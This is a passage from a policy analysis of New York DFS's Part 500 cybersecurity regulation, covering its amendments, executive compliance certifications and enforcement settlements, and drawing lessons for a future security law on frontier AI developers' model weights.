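DFS dropped the weekly scanning requirement first, replacing it in the November text without explanation. It may have thought that no single interval could suit every system, but it could have kept a minimum frequency and let firms scan riskier systems more often.

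DFS dropped the requirement for outside risk assessors after commenters called it burdensome and ill-advised, according to JD Supra. This was probably the most damaging concession. So much of Part 500 depends on the risk assessment that getting an independent opinion every three years seems a modest burden for a company with more than 2,000 employees or $1 billion in revenue.

DFS accepted the argument for internal auditors but refused to add further conditions on their independence, saying that such limits might not suit every firm. It dropped the yearly minimum for audits only in the final text. According to JD Supra, DFS observed in its comments on that version that many Class A companies already conduct more than one audit a year. That is a weak reason, because a yearly minimum would have affected only the companies that audit less often.

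Other concessions had better technical reasons. The November draft required Class A companies to block common passwords on all accounts unless the CISO documented that this was infeasible. Commenters pointed out that a company may be unable to do this on an outside supplier's application. DFS then limited the strict requirement to systems that the company owns or controls, and required blocking elsewhere "wherever feasible".

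DFS also withdrew a proposal to require firms reporting noncompliance to send it a list of every system needing material improvement. Commenters had warned that such a list would show attackers which systems to target. Firms now keep those records themselves and produce them on request, which seems sensible for AI developers too.

DFS also narrowed the definition of a Class A company. The July draft had no $20 million minimum and counted the employees of every affiliate, so even a tiny licensed subsidiary of a global company would have been Class A. DFS added the minimum in November and the condition about shared systems the following June.

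By contrast, DFS tightened the requirement for multi-factor authentication. The July draft kept the old risk-based wording and made authentication compulsory only for remote access and privileged accounts, but by June 2023 the requirement covered every individual. DFS had good reason to be strict, since it regards weak authentication as the most exploited gap in cybersecurity breaches, according to Hogan Lovells' *NYDFS final set of cybersecurity requirements under amended Part 500 take effect*.

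### Whether named controls go stale

A list of controls can become outdated when it requires something that no longer makes sense or accepts something that attackers have learned to defeat. The federal HIPAA Security Rule for health data, whose safeguards date largely from 2003, is often cited as a warning. DFS tried to avoid this problem by describing most controls in general terms. According to a passage that Levine quotes, it "generally attempts to avoid mandating the use of specific techniques or technologies".

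The definition of multi-factor authentication is good evidence for this approach. Its three categories have not changed since 2017, and only the text-message example has become outdated. JD Supra's *New York publishes FAQs on enhanced multi-factor authentication rules* notes that the regulation does not require any specific type. A firm can therefore adopt a newer method, such as a cryptographic key on a phone that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, without waiting for DFS to amend the rule.

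The backup rule improved in the same way. The July 2022 draft required backups "isolated from network connections". A cloud copy that nobody can alter or delete for a month would arguably have failed that test, even though it could protect against most ransomware. The final wording requires adequate protection without specifying the method.

"Industry standards" is another phrase that can stay current without amendment. When the industry abandons a weak form of encryption, the legal duty changes too. But this works only where an industry has standards worth following, as it does for encryption. For protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service, the phrase might require little more than what developers already do.

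Product category names are likely to become outdated sooner. "Endpoint detection and response" and "privileged access management" are current vendor terms, and vendors often rename and merge their products. The CISO can approve an equally effective replacement for endpoint detection, but not for privileged access management. A company with a better way to manage privileged access must therefore either argue that its method fits the term or buy a product it doesn't need. The July 2022 draft named a narrower tool, the password vault, but allowed a substitute. A drafter who names a type of product should probably allow substitutes too.

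Allowing substitute controls helps much less when a permitted control becomes too weak. Some firms use an app that sends a login request to an employee's phone. An attacker who has the password can keep sending requests until the employee tires and taps "approve". DFS still accepts these apps, and the provisions on substitutes don't require a firm to replace them. According to Mayer Brown, DFS recommends safeguards in its published answers, such as making the user match a number on the login screen, showing where the request came from and limiting repeated attempts. These are recommendations, but a firm that ignored them and then suffered such an attack would have trouble defending its choice.

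DFS can issue and change this kind of advice quickly. It published six answers on authentication on December 10, 2025, and had revised two of them by late February. The December version of one answer excluded "policy-based mechanisms that do not confirm identity". The revision accepts some policy-based mechanisms if they provide cryptographic proof and use certificates that nobody can export. In the other, on public websites, DFS first listed what a CISO should consider before deciding against multi-factor authentication. It now says these sites generally don't need it and lists the exceptions. Both revisions look like improvements, but a firm that designed its systems around the December answers may have wasted some of the work.

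Neither general wording nor substitutes can add a control that is missing from the list. The 2017 rule did not specifically require endpoint detection, central logging or protected backups. A careful firm might have adopted all three because of its risk assessment, but DFS had to amend the rule to require them of other firms. DFS took 15 months to get from the first draft to the final text, then gave firms another year to protect their backups and 18 months to adopt endpoint detection and central logging. An AI security law would start with less experience of which controls work, so its first list would probably have more gaps. The law could require the regulator to review the list every year and give the regulator a faster way to add controls.

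## Making executives certify compliance and checking what they sign

DFS supervises thousands of firms and could hardly inspect each one every year, so Part 500 makes firms report on themselves. By April 15 each year, a covered entity must tell the department whether it "materially complied" with the regulation during the previous calendar year. Its highest-ranking executive and its CISO both sign the filing. Small firms with a partial exemption must file too, but only about the sections that apply to them. A firm with several licenses files once for each, and an affiliate cannot file on its behalf.

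### From the evidence to the signature

The firm starts by gathering evidence, because Section 500.17(b) requires a certification to rest on data and documents "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" material compliance. For multi-factor authentication, the evidence might be a login system report showing which accounts use a second factor, along with the CISO's written approvals of any substitutes. The signers can't rely solely on the security team's assurances, because their signatures also confirm that they have reviewed the supporting material, according to BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?*

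If the firm materially complied with every section that applies to it, it files a certification. Otherwise it files an acknowledgment of noncompliance, which lists each section it failed to meet, describes the failure, and either gives a timetable for fixing it or confirms that the firm has already fixed it. DFS may later ask for a more detailed timetable.

A firm sends DFS its certification without the supporting evidence, which it keeps for five years and produces on request. Its records must also identify any systems that needed material improvement and its plans to fix them, even if it certified compliance. An examiner would probably want to read that list first. DFS also expects the firm to record why it chose to certify compliance or acknowledge noncompliance.

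If a firm has no CISO, the senior officer in charge of the security program signs instead. An outside CISO who works for several clients may sign if he or she actually oversees the program and enforces the security policy. But NYDFS's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* notes that contracts with outside CISOs typically limit their responsibility, and in that case the firm's own senior officer can sign.

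### What the form looked like before 2023

Under the 2017 rule, a firm could certify only that it "is in compliance". NYDFS's *Instructions on How to File Certification of Compliance* told firms to submit the certification only if they complied with every portion of the rule that applied to them. But the rule required every firm to file, so a firm that discovered any gap, even a minor one it fixed quickly, had to either miss the filing or make a false one.

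This also made the filings uninformative. A certification from a firm with excellent security looked the same as one from a firm that hadn't checked, and NYDFS (2017) did not require firms to explain their certifications. The National Law Review reports that DFS later called four years of certifications by the dental insurer Healthplex improper because of gaps in its authentication.

The 2023 amendment lowered the standard to material compliance and let firms that missed it file an admission instead. The new filing rules took effect on December 1, 2023, according to Troutman Pepper's *New Amendments to NY DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), so April 2024 was the first time firms chose between certifying compliance and admitting noncompliance.

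The amendment also began requiring two signatures. One commenter had asked DFS to accept a signature from either the CISO or the chief executive. Levine reports that DFS refused because it wanted both the person who runs the security program and the person who runs the business to be involved. DFS's rule on screening transactions for money laundering and sanctions is less demanding, accepting a certification from either the whole board or one senior officer.

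### A rollout that was 92% complete

On January 1, 2026, a licensed mortgage lender requires multi-factor authentication on 920 of its 1,000 user accounts. The other 80 accept a password alone until the lender finishes the rollout on September 1, and the CISO has approved no substitute for them. The requirement to cover every user took effect in November 2025, so the lender falls short of section 500.12 for the first eight months of 2026. By April 15, 2027, it has to say whether it materially complied during 2026.

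Part 500 does not define "materially". In an answer on its website in early 2024, NYDFS told firms to ask whether a lapse was "significant in the overall context" of their circumstances. They should consider their size, their industry, the data they hold, how long the lapse lasted and what harm it could have done. Failing to conduct a risk assessment is material. A single brief, inadvertent lapse with little or no impact probably isn't, but several small lapses can add up to a material one.

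The lender has a case for certifying. Most of its accounts complied all year, and all of them did by the fall. The 80 late accounts might belong to branch staff who use only a scheduling tool that holds no customer data and connects to nothing else. DFS told commenters that "nowhere does Part 500 require perfect compliance" (quoted in Levine). InsureReinsure (2026) calls material compliance a "judgment call" that a firm makes in light of its risk assessment and should document carefully.

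The lender might also argue that only its position at the end of the year matters, but relying on that would be unwise because the regulation's certification covers compliance "during the prior calendar year". WilmerHale did describe the certification for 2023 as applying "as of December 31, 2023", and the lender would easily pass on that reading.

The case for an acknowledgment looks stronger. The lapse lasted eight months and the lender knew about it, so the lender can't call it short or inadvertent. Section 500.12 applies to "any individual accessing any information systems", so 92% coverage is not enough. According to Paul Hastings, DFS staff said at a February 2026 webinar that incomplete coverage and waivers for senior leaders were among the most common failures.

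Which accounts lack multifactor authentication also matters more than the percentage that have it. If the 80 include the people who administer the lender's systems, an intruder could do serious damage with just one of their passwords. Cooley's *NYDFS Sharpens Its Focus on Multifactor Authentication* advises firms to enforce authentication consistently, "particularly for privileged users and cloud platforms".

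On these facts the lender should probably file the acknowledgment, unless it can show that the 80 accounts gave no access to anything sensitive. It would name section 500.12, describe the gap, and confirm that it closed the gap on September 1. If the CISO had reviewed those accounts before the year began and approved, in writing, other controls that were about as secure, the lender would have complied with section 500.12 all along, but an approval written the following spring would not help.

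The lender can be in violation whichever filing it makes. A material failure to comply with any section for 24 hours is a violation, and acknowledging it brings no immunity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) argued that firms that can demonstrate compliance should be protected from liability, but DFS thought such safe harbors unnecessary. Candor may still reduce the penalty, because the superintendent must weigh the lender's good faith, its cooperation, and whether it gave false or misleading information.

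This gives firms a reason to certify in doubtful cases. A firm that files an acknowledgment alerts DFS to a problem immediately, while DFS might not discover a questionable certification for years, if ever. But DFS can act against a firm for a false filing, and Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* warns that the person who signs it could be personally liable. An AI security law could encourage developers to admit gaps by capping the penalty for those they report and repair promptly. The cap would have to be fairly high, or developers would choose to finish late and pay the penalty.

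### The CISO's report and the board

Section 500.4 requires the CISO to report in writing at least once a year to the board or a board committee. The report must cover, where applicable, the program's overall effectiveness, material risks and the year's material security events. The 2017 version already required a report on the program and material risks, but the CISO only had to "consider" the program's effectiveness and past events. The amendment required the report to cover both and to include plans for fixing material inadequacies. The CISO must also report significant events and program changes without waiting for the yearly report.

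DFS can compare the certification with the CISO's report to the board, which helps deter false certifications. If a CISO reports a material inadequacy to the board in November and then signs a clean certification in April, DFS can demand both documents and ask what changed.

The board must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with advisers if necessary; require management to run a security program; regularly review management's reports; and confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources. While DFS was drafting the amendment, commenters objected that directors lacked the expertise to approve security policies. DFS was unpersuaded, but the final text lets a senior officer approve the policies instead of the board.

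Directors still get most of their information about the security program from the people who run it. If a firm has no board or equivalent body, the regulation assigns the board's duties to the senior officers responsible for the program, who then oversee their own work.

### Audits and examinations

The independent audits of Class A companies are a further check. The auditors must be "free to make decisions not influenced by" the company or its owners, managers and employees, but internal auditors are employees who depend on the company for pay and promotion. Having them report to a board committee can reduce this conflict, but Part 500 does not require it.

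The regulation also does not require the auditors to test the yearly certification or send their findings to DFS, although DFS can demand the audit report. A drafter who wants the audit to support the certification should require the auditor to check a sample of the evidence before the executives sign.

DFS does its own checks using examinations, questionnaires and data about firms' systems from outside sources, including commercial scans. It began combining these methods in a pilot in December 2021, and it uses yearly filings, incident reports and earlier examination reports to judge each firm's risk. The methods have different weaknesses. An outside scan might find an outdated server connected to the internet but can't show who has access to an internal database. DFS can ask about that access in a questionnaire, but it then relies on the firm's own answer.

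Examiners can look at the systems themselves. According to Paul Hastings' summary of the February webinar, DFS staff said they will look at how a firm has set up multi-factor authentication and what policies enforce it, and will not "simply check a box" when the firm claims to have it. Data Protection Report adds that DFS expects firms to show that their coverage is complete and that any exceptions are well documented.

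DFS doesn't let firms treat a certification as proof either. A bank that hires another covered entity as a supplier still has to assess the supplier's security, because DFS says that relying solely on a certification is not adequate due diligence. A company that rents computing power to an AI developer, or buys access to its models, should be equally cautious about the developer's certification.

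### Notices during the year

Some news can't wait until April. The table shows what section 500.17 requires firms to report as it happens.

| Event | Deadline | What the firm sends |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident at the firm, an affiliate or an outside supplier | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | A notice, followed by material changes and new information |
| Extortion payment | 24 hours after paying | A notice of the payment |
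| Extortion payment, full explanation | 30 days after paying | Why payment was necessary, what alternatives the firm considered, and how it checked that the payment was legal, including under U.S. sanctions |

A security event counts as an incident if it affects the firm and the firm must notify another government or supervisory body about it. It also counts if it is reasonably likely to materially harm a material part of normal operations, or if it puts ransomware in a material part of the firm's systems. An event at a supplier can count too, and the affected firm must report it even if the supplier has already reported it.

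NYDFS accepts that the first notice may contain little information. It uses the notices to learn how attackers work and to warn other firms. Firms need not report most failed attacks, but NYDFS asks them to report serious ones, such as an attack that demanded exceptional attention from senior staff. It says it does not intend to penalize good-faith judgments about which to report. It also recommends against paying ransoms, though Part 500 doesn't prohibit payment.

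DFS can compare the notices with the yearly filing. If the mortgage lender had reported in June that a thief got in through one of its password-only accounts, it would have struggled to certify compliance the following April.

The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the firm determines that an incident occurred, not from the intrusion. A firm that investigates slowly therefore has a later deadline, although it must still report "as promptly as possible".

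For AI developers, the definition of an incident has a more serious gap. A thief may copy model weights without altering the originals, using ransomware or, arguably, harming normal operations. The theft might then be reportable only if another law already required the developer to notify a government body. The gap matters less for banks because other laws require notice when thieves take customers' data. An AI law should list the theft of weights, and probably a serious attempt at it, as a reportable incident in its own right.

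### Whether a signature changes behavior

An executive who has to sign a compliance certification is more likely to ask questions first, and may uncover problems that a middle manager would have kept quiet. This is probably the best reason to require a signature, and it fits DFS's wish to have both signers involved. But it is a prediction about behavior, and DFS offered no measurements to support it in the reply that Levine quotes.

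Levine compares the two signatures with those required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Under that law, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify its financial reports. Levine compares the legal requirements but gives no evidence that certification made the reports more accurate, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether signatures will improve security.

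Even if financial reporting clearly improved after Sarbanes-Oxley, it would be difficult to draw lessons from that for Part 500. Besides requiring executives' signatures, the law created a new regulator for auditors and made companies assess their internal financial controls. A simple comparison of misstatements before and after 2002 therefore could not isolate the effect of the signatures.

An executive who willfully certifies a false financial report can face up to 20 years in prison, while Part 500 contains no criminal penalty of its own. Accounting errors are also easier to count than security breaches. Companies restate their accounts when they find errors, but a firm with a weak login system may never learn that someone got in.

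DFS could produce better evidence from its own records. Each year it could examine a random sample of the firms that certified compliance and publish how many had material gaps. That would show how reliable the certifications are, although it would not prove that signing caused anyone to improve. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies, so it could check every certification but would have too few cases for a convincing statistical study.

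### Paperwork and scapegoats

One objection to certification is that it rewards firms for keeping good files. Big I New York, a trade group for insurance agents, tells agencies to complete a checklist of the requirements and file the certification if every answer is "yes". That is sensible advice for an agency with five employees, but in a large company it could lead skilled staff to spend the spring collecting screenshots instead of fixing the systems.

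The reply to this objection is that outsiders can't check anything without records. If a company's file states that every server sends its logs to a central system, an examiner can pick ten servers and check. Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance For Cybersecurity* reports that DFS, in its letter of September 10, 2026, asked for records that connect each risk to a control. It also reports that examinations and investigations had found risk decisions that nobody documented and risks that nobody owned. A firm with those problems would struggle to fix its weaknesses, whatever it filed. But if examiners only read the file and don't test the servers, the objection is right.

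The other objection is that the CISO must sign for a program that other people pay for. DFS also expects the CISO to know what everyone else in the program is doing and confirm that it complies. In replies to comments quoted by JD Supra, DFS said that the CISO "cannot simply delegate" part of this oversight and not be involved. If the chief executive refuses to buy a necessary tool and an intruder gets in, the CISO will still have signed the certification.

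The June 2023 draft defined the CISO as someone with adequate authority, including the ability to direct sufficient resources to security. DFS explained that this was not a "blank check" and that the CISO would still go through the normal budget process. SIFMA (2023), writing with the Bank Policy Institute, objected that the wording could make CISOs responsible if management failed to provide the money. The associations asked DFS to delete the wording or make clear that management was responsible.

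The final definition of a CISO no longer includes any authority over resources. The board's duty to confirm resources puts responsibility for the budget closer to the people who control it, but a CISO who needs more money has lost a useful argument.

The second signature gives the CISO some protection, because the chief executive can't easily blame the CISO for a statement they both signed. The CISO's written reports to the board also help if they describe the missing tool and what it would cost. A CISO can also refuse to sign a certification and insist on an acknowledgment of noncompliance. This gives the CISO bargaining power in the weeks before the April 15 deadline, but a CISO who uses it could be fired, and Part 500 itself offers no protection against dismissal. An AI law that requires a security chief's signature should add that protection and let the security chief explain a refusal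 directly to the regulator.

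## What enforcement cases show

DFS reached its first full settlement under Part 500 in March 2021, four years after the regulation took effect. By October 2025, it had settled with 27 firms under Superintendent Adrienne Harris alone, for more than $144 million in fines, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Superintendent Harris Secures More Than $19 Million from Auto Insurance Companies* (2025). These cases are good evidence of which duties DFS can prove a firm has broken, but much weaker evidence of whether the regulation prevents break-ins.

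### What counts as a violation

Under section 500.20, a single prohibited act or missed obligation is a violation. The section's two examples are an intruder reaching nonpublic information because the firm broke another section, and the firm materially failing to comply with any section for 24 hours.

The regulation's examples of violations don't limit the general rule, because NYDFS introduced them with the words "without limitation". A lapse of a few hours could therefore be a violation, and NYDFS doesn't have to prove that anyone stole anything. A firm that thinks its lapse was too small to punish has to rely mainly on NYDFS's discretion.

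The text also leaves unclear how many violations a long lapse counts as. The mortgage lender that left 80 accounts without multi-factor authentication from January 1 to September 1 was out of compliance for 243 days. That might be one violation, or 243 if each "24-hour period" counts separately. Part 500 does not set penalty amounts. The superintendent sets them under the Banking Law, the Insurance Law or the Financial Services Law, and if the statute caps the penalty for each violation, counting each day separately would allow a much larger total.

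Section 500.20 lists 16 penalty factors but gives no formula for combining them. The superintendent must consider harm to consumers and the firm's good faith, cooperation and finances. Other factors are whether the firm acted deliberately, whether it ignored problems that examiners had already raised, how far the board took part, how many violations there were and how long they lasted, and any penalties from other regulators. The last factor is whatever else "justice and the public interest require".

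An AI regulator could borrow most of this list, but harm to consumers would be a poor guide, because the people harmed by a theft of model weights may not be the developer's customers. The regulator would have to rely on the gravity of the violation and the public interest, which are the two vaguest factors.

The intrusions in the cases below had all happened by November 2023, so the cases show how DFS enforced the regulation's older wording, not the stricter duties that took effect in 2024 and 2025.

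### Break-ins through email

The first settlement imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Residential Mortgage Services, a Maine-based lender licensed in New York. An attacker had broken into a single email account. According to Debevoise (2021), the company did not notify DFS, investigate whether the attacker had seen private data, or meet its duties under various states' breach notification laws. It had also never done a comprehensive risk assessment (Arnold & Porter, *NYDFS Continues Tough Enforcement of New York's Cybersecurity Regulation*, 2021).

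DFS discovered the break-in during a routine examination in March 2020. The company filed its certification of compliance for 2019 during that examination, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Having to certify did not lead the company to make a final check of its files, even though examiners were already asking questions.

A month later, National Securities, a brokerage, agreed to pay $3 million. It had failed to give DFS timely notice of two intrusions, in April 2018 and March 2019. Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* reports that the firm did not have multi-factor authentication or an equivalent on email for all users until August 2020. The firm also had gaps in some outside applications that gave access to its internal network and customers' data. Debevoise's *Effective Access Controls, Timely Breach Notification and Other Takeaways*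 (2021) adds that independent contractors got multi-factor authentication a year later than certain employees.

DFS treated National Securities' certification of compliance for 2018 as false and counted it as a separate violation, in addition to the missing authentication and the late notices. Alston & Bird describes this as the first announced order to fault a firm specifically for a false certification. DFS also barred the firm from paying the penalty with insurance money. A lawyer quoted in Lowenstein Sandler's *Two Settlements Show NYDFS' Hidden Power to Use Other States' Breach Laws* did not remember seeing that condition before in a cybersecurity case. It makes sense as deterrence, since a firm that can pass its fine to an insurer has less reason to avoid one.

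Healthplex, the dental insurance firm whose four years of certifications DFS later called improper, settled for $2 million in August 2025. In 2021 an employee received an email about an incoming fax and entered a password to read it. According to Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*, this gave an attacker access to a mailbox with more than 100,000 emails collected over 20 years, which included Social Security numbers and health information.

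DFS cited two main failures by Healthplex. The company had moved its email to a new system in 2021 without requiring multi-factor authentication for web access, in breach of section 500.12, and it had no policy for deleting old data from that system, in breach of section 500.13 (Steptoe, *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*). The second failure explains much of the damage, because a stolen password would have exposed far less if the mailbox had held only one year of email. In the settlement, Healthplex agreed to hire an independent auditor to examine its authentication controls, according to the National Law Review.

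Rocket Mortgage, the country's largest mortgage lender, settled a similar case in November 2026 for $2 million. Intruders had broken into employees' email six times between December 2019 and August 2021, and Rocket reported none of the break-ins to DFS. Examiners learned of them during a visit in October 2021, according to *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026). In three of the break-ins, a software migration had left the account without multi-factor authentication, much as happened at Healthplex. Migrations seem to be a weak point because a compliant firm can lose the control during one without anyone deciding to remove it.

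In the other three break-ins, Rocket had multi-factor authentication, but the employee approved the intruder's request. Those accounts would have complied with a rule that only required multi-factor authentication to be switched on.

### Driver's license numbers from insurance quotes

The largest group of cases concerns car insurance quote websites. Starting in November 2020, attackers used GEICO's public quoting tools to obtain driver's license numbers, then exploited weaknesses in a similar tool for its agents. They took the data of 116,000 New Yorkers, and criminals later used it to claim unemployment benefits, according to Hunton's *NY AG and NYDFS Announce $11.3 Million Data Breach Settlement*.

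In April 2021, attackers used stolen logins to get into Travelers' portal for agents, which required a password but no second factor. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Insurance Companies Face $11.3 Million in Fines Due to Cybersecurity Failures* (2024), the breach exposed the license numbers of about 4,000 New Yorkers.

The two insurers settled with DFS and the state attorney general in November 2024. GEICO paid $9.75 million, as Insurance Journal's *New York Fines GEICO $9.75M, Travelers $1.5M Over Auto Insurance Cyber Breaches* (2024) reports, and Travelers paid the rest of the $11.3 million total. The fines came to about $84 per affected New Yorker at GEICO and nearly $390 at Travelers, so they weren't proportional to the number of victims. Both companies also agreed to improve their security.

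In October 2025 another eight auto insurers agreed to pay DFS a total of $19.1 million over similar attacks. According to Orrick (2025), investigators found that weak controls had let attackers reach the license numbers and dates of birth of hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers through quoting applications and agent portals. Each insurer agreed to review how outsiders could reach the personal data on its systems.

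DFS had warned all its regulated firms about these attacks in letters of February 16 and March 30, 2021. The Travelers breach came that April. A few weeks is not long to change an agents' portal, but the timing shows the limits of relying on guidance.

Two of the eight, Farmers and Infinity, also reported their breaches late. They paid an average of $2.5 million, compared with $2.35 million for the other six. The companies differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of late notice. But if DFS did increase the penalties for it, the increase was probably small.

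### Ransomware, a supplier's flaw and a help desk

Order Express, a small money transmitter, provides the best example of DFS judging the quality of a risk assessment. On September 7, 2022, the company noticed that its servers were having trouble connecting. It shut down its network and later found that ransomware had encrypted just over half of the servers. It reported the incident to DFS on time.

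The company carried out a yearly risk assessment, but DFS alleged that it covered general operational and technology risks without sufficiently considering the company's own cybersecurity risks or testing whether its controls worked. According to National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*, DFS treated the inadequate assessment as a breach of two sections, because section 500.9 requires an adequate assessment and section 500.2 requires a program based on it. DFS also alleged a breach of section 500.3, because the company's policies on updating software covered only some of the outside products it used.

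Order Express settled in August 2026 for $250,000 after fixing the deficiencies. DFS took account of its cooperation, its size and revenue, and its partial exemption from Part 500.

Delta Dental paid $2.25 million in April 2026 to settle an NYDFS case that arose from a flaw in another company's software. In May 2023 a ransomware gang began exploiting a previously unknown weakness in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool. The attackers took about 60,000 of Delta Dental's files, which contained patient information, according to Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS*. Delta Dental could not have repaired a flaw that nobody had reported, and the case centered on two things it could control, its response to the incident and how long it kept data (WilmerHale, *Incident Response and Data Retention Protocols at Center of NYDFS Enforcement Action*, 2026).

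Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* notes that the federal HIPAA rules focus on who may see health data, while section 500.13 requires a policy for deleting data the firm no longer needs. An insurer that followed only HIPAA could miss this duty. A frontier developer could likewise overlook the need to delete old copies of a model, which a thief could steal as easily as the current one. But section 500.13's disposal duty would not apply to model weights, because it covers only personal and health information.

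Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company that Rocket later bought, disclosed in November 2023 that a breach had exposed the data of 14.7 million current and former customers. The attackers called its help desk, pretended to be employees and got temporary passwords. Mr. Cooper's $4.75 million settlement came on the same day as Rocket's. Any rule about model weights should account for this method, because a developer with excellent login technology could still lose an account to a convincing caller.

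### Which duties are easiest to enforce

The table lists the main failures in each case. A dash means only that the duty was not a main ground of the case, and the firm may still have failed to meet it.

| Case | Penalty | Missing named control | Weak assessment, program or policy | Late or missing notice | False certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services, 2021 | $1.5 million | – | No comprehensive risk assessment | DFS not notified | – |
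| National Securities, 2021 | $3 million | Multi-factor authentication | – | Two late notices | 2018 |
| GEICO, 2024 | $9.75 million | – | Poorly protected quoting tools | – | – |
| Travelers, 2024 | $1.55 million | Multi-factor authentication | – | – | – |
| Eight auto insurers, 2025 | $19.1 million in total | – | Poorly protected quoting tools | Farmers and Infinity | – |
| Healthplex, 2025 | $2 million | Multi-factor authentication | No disposal policy for email | – | Four years |
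| Delta Dental, 2026 | $2.25 million | – | Data disposal and incident response | – | – |
| Order Express, 2026 | $250,000 | – | Inadequate risk assessment, narrow update policy | – | – |
| Rocket and Mr. Cooper, 2026 | $6.75 million in total | Multi-factor authentication | Inadequate safeguards | Six unreported events at Rocket | – |

Missing multi-factor authentication is probably the easiest violation to prove. An investigator could check in an afternoon whether the portal at Travelers required a second factor. Late notice is nearly as easy to prove once DFS knows when the firm determined that it had an incident. The firm's emails will usually show that date, although a firm can make it unclear by avoiding the determination.

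A regulator can also easily prove that a document is missing. Residential Mortgage Services could hardly defend the quality of a risk assessment it had never made. Order Express had made one, so DFS had to read it and explain why it was too generic. The case shows that DFS can do this, but the company was small, it had already suffered a ransomware attack, and the penalty was the smallest in the table. A frontier developer would have a much longer assessment and experts to defend it.

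The quoting-tool cases fall in between. The regulation did not mention quoting tools, so DFS relied on the general duty to have policies and controls that protect customers' data. Its case was strong because attackers had taken large amounts of that data. Without a theft, DFS would have found it harder to show that the same tools were badly protected.

DFS has mostly charged false certification in addition to other violations. Under the 2017 standard of full compliance, it could prove another violation and then point out that the firm had certified compliance that year. Under the newer standard of material compliance, DFS must also show that the lapse was significant enough to make the certification false, which makes the charge harder to prove but more meaningful when DFS brings it.

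The duty to notify DFS of incidents can discourage firms from reporting them. Order Express reported on time, and its report led to the investigation that ended in its fine. Rocket did not report its six events, and DFS learned of them only because examiners visited. Wiley's *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* warns that a delayed report can become "the entry point for a wider compliance audit", but a prompt report can too. A firm will report readily only if it expects to be worse off if it stays silent. That requires examiners who look for unreported incidents, and a penalty for silence well above the small difference in penalties among the eight auto insurers.

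### What the cases can't show about breaches

These cases don't show whether Part 500 made New York's financial firms harder to break into. In most of them, a firm reported an intrusion and DFS then looked for violations. The exceptions in the table, Residential Mortgage Services and Rocket, also involved break-ins, but examiners happened to find those. The cases therefore leave out firms whose controls stopped an attack, as well as firms that had terrible security but good luck.

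Missing multi-factor authentication may well be a common cause of breaches, but these cases can't establish that it causes most of them. They don't show how many firms lacked it and had no breach, or how many had it and lost data anyway. The 27 firms in the DFS count are also less than 1% of the more than 3,000 institutions DFS regulated in 2025.

All these cases settled, so no judge had to decide whether DFS read the regulation correctly. Firms settle for many reasons, including the cost of fighting their own supervisor. A drafter should be careful about treating DFS's position in a consent order as established law.

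Supporters sometimes count the settlements as a success in themselves. James Lee, president of the Identity Theft Resource Center, told LaMantia that the Rocket and Mr. Cooper settlements showed the strength of the regulation and that consumers "should feel good about it". The settlements do show that DFS can collect a fine, but Rocket's came more than five years after the last of its six break-ins, and a settlement that late gives customers less reassurance.

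A proper test of Part 500's effect on security would compare firms under the rule with similar firms outside it, before and after 2017. It would need an outcome measure that the rule doesn't distort. Counts of reported breaches would be misleading because Part 500 requires reporting, so the count could rise even as security improved. Fraud losses or the results of outside scans might work better.

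A comparison group would also be hard to find. Large insurers usually run one security program for the whole country, so a New York rule may change their systems everywhere. DFS says the regulation has served as a model for the Federal Trade Commission, several states and the national association of insurance regulators. If so, many firms outside New York now have similar duties, and if a study found no difference between them and New York firms, the reason might be that both had improved.

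Researchers could learn more by comparing security spending and losses at firms just above and just below the exemption thresholds. A firm with slightly less than $7.5 million in revenue is exempt from several duties, including those on encryption and penetration tests, while a slightly larger one may not be. Firms can also qualify through their staff numbers or assets, which complicates the comparison, and the results would apply to small financial firms, which are very different from frontier AI developers.

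### Whether the fines would deter an AI developer

DFS must consider a firm's finances when it sets a penalty, but its penalties do not rise in proportion to them. Among the eight auto insurers, Liberty Mutual, one of the largest property insurers in the country, paid $2.7 million, while Metromile, a far smaller company, paid $2.05 million. Mr. Cooper's penalty for exposing its customers' data was roughly 1/3,000 of the $14.2 billion Rocket paid to buy the company.

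Order Express, the small firm in the table, may have been the most burdened by its fine. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) estimates that the company paid at least 3.3% of its yearly revenue. The estimate assumes it earned less than $7.5 million, the revenue limit for the exemption. Order Express could have qualified through its staff numbers or assets instead, in which case its revenue may be higher and the percentage lower.

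A frontier developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue would earn about $4.6 million an hour. GEICO's $9.75 million penalty, the largest in the table, would equal roughly two hours of that revenue. DFS collected $575 million in penalties for violations of every kind over five years, according to *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). The developer would earn that in a little over five days. A fine at the rate estimated for Order Express would be about $1.3 billion, which any board would take seriously.

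How well a fine deters also depends on how likely it is to be imposed. Suppose the developer could save $100 million by postponing a project to isolate its model weights, and expects a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined. The fine would have to exceed $400 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. With a fine the size of GEICO's, the expected penalty would be about $2.4 million, and the developer could expect to gain more than $97 million from the delay.

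Slow enforcement further weakens the threat of penalties. GEICO settled four years after the attacks on it began, and Order Express settled nearly four years after its ransomware attack. A frontier developer that paid a penalty in 2030 for a security gap in 2026 would probably have retired the model involved by then, and might have different executives.

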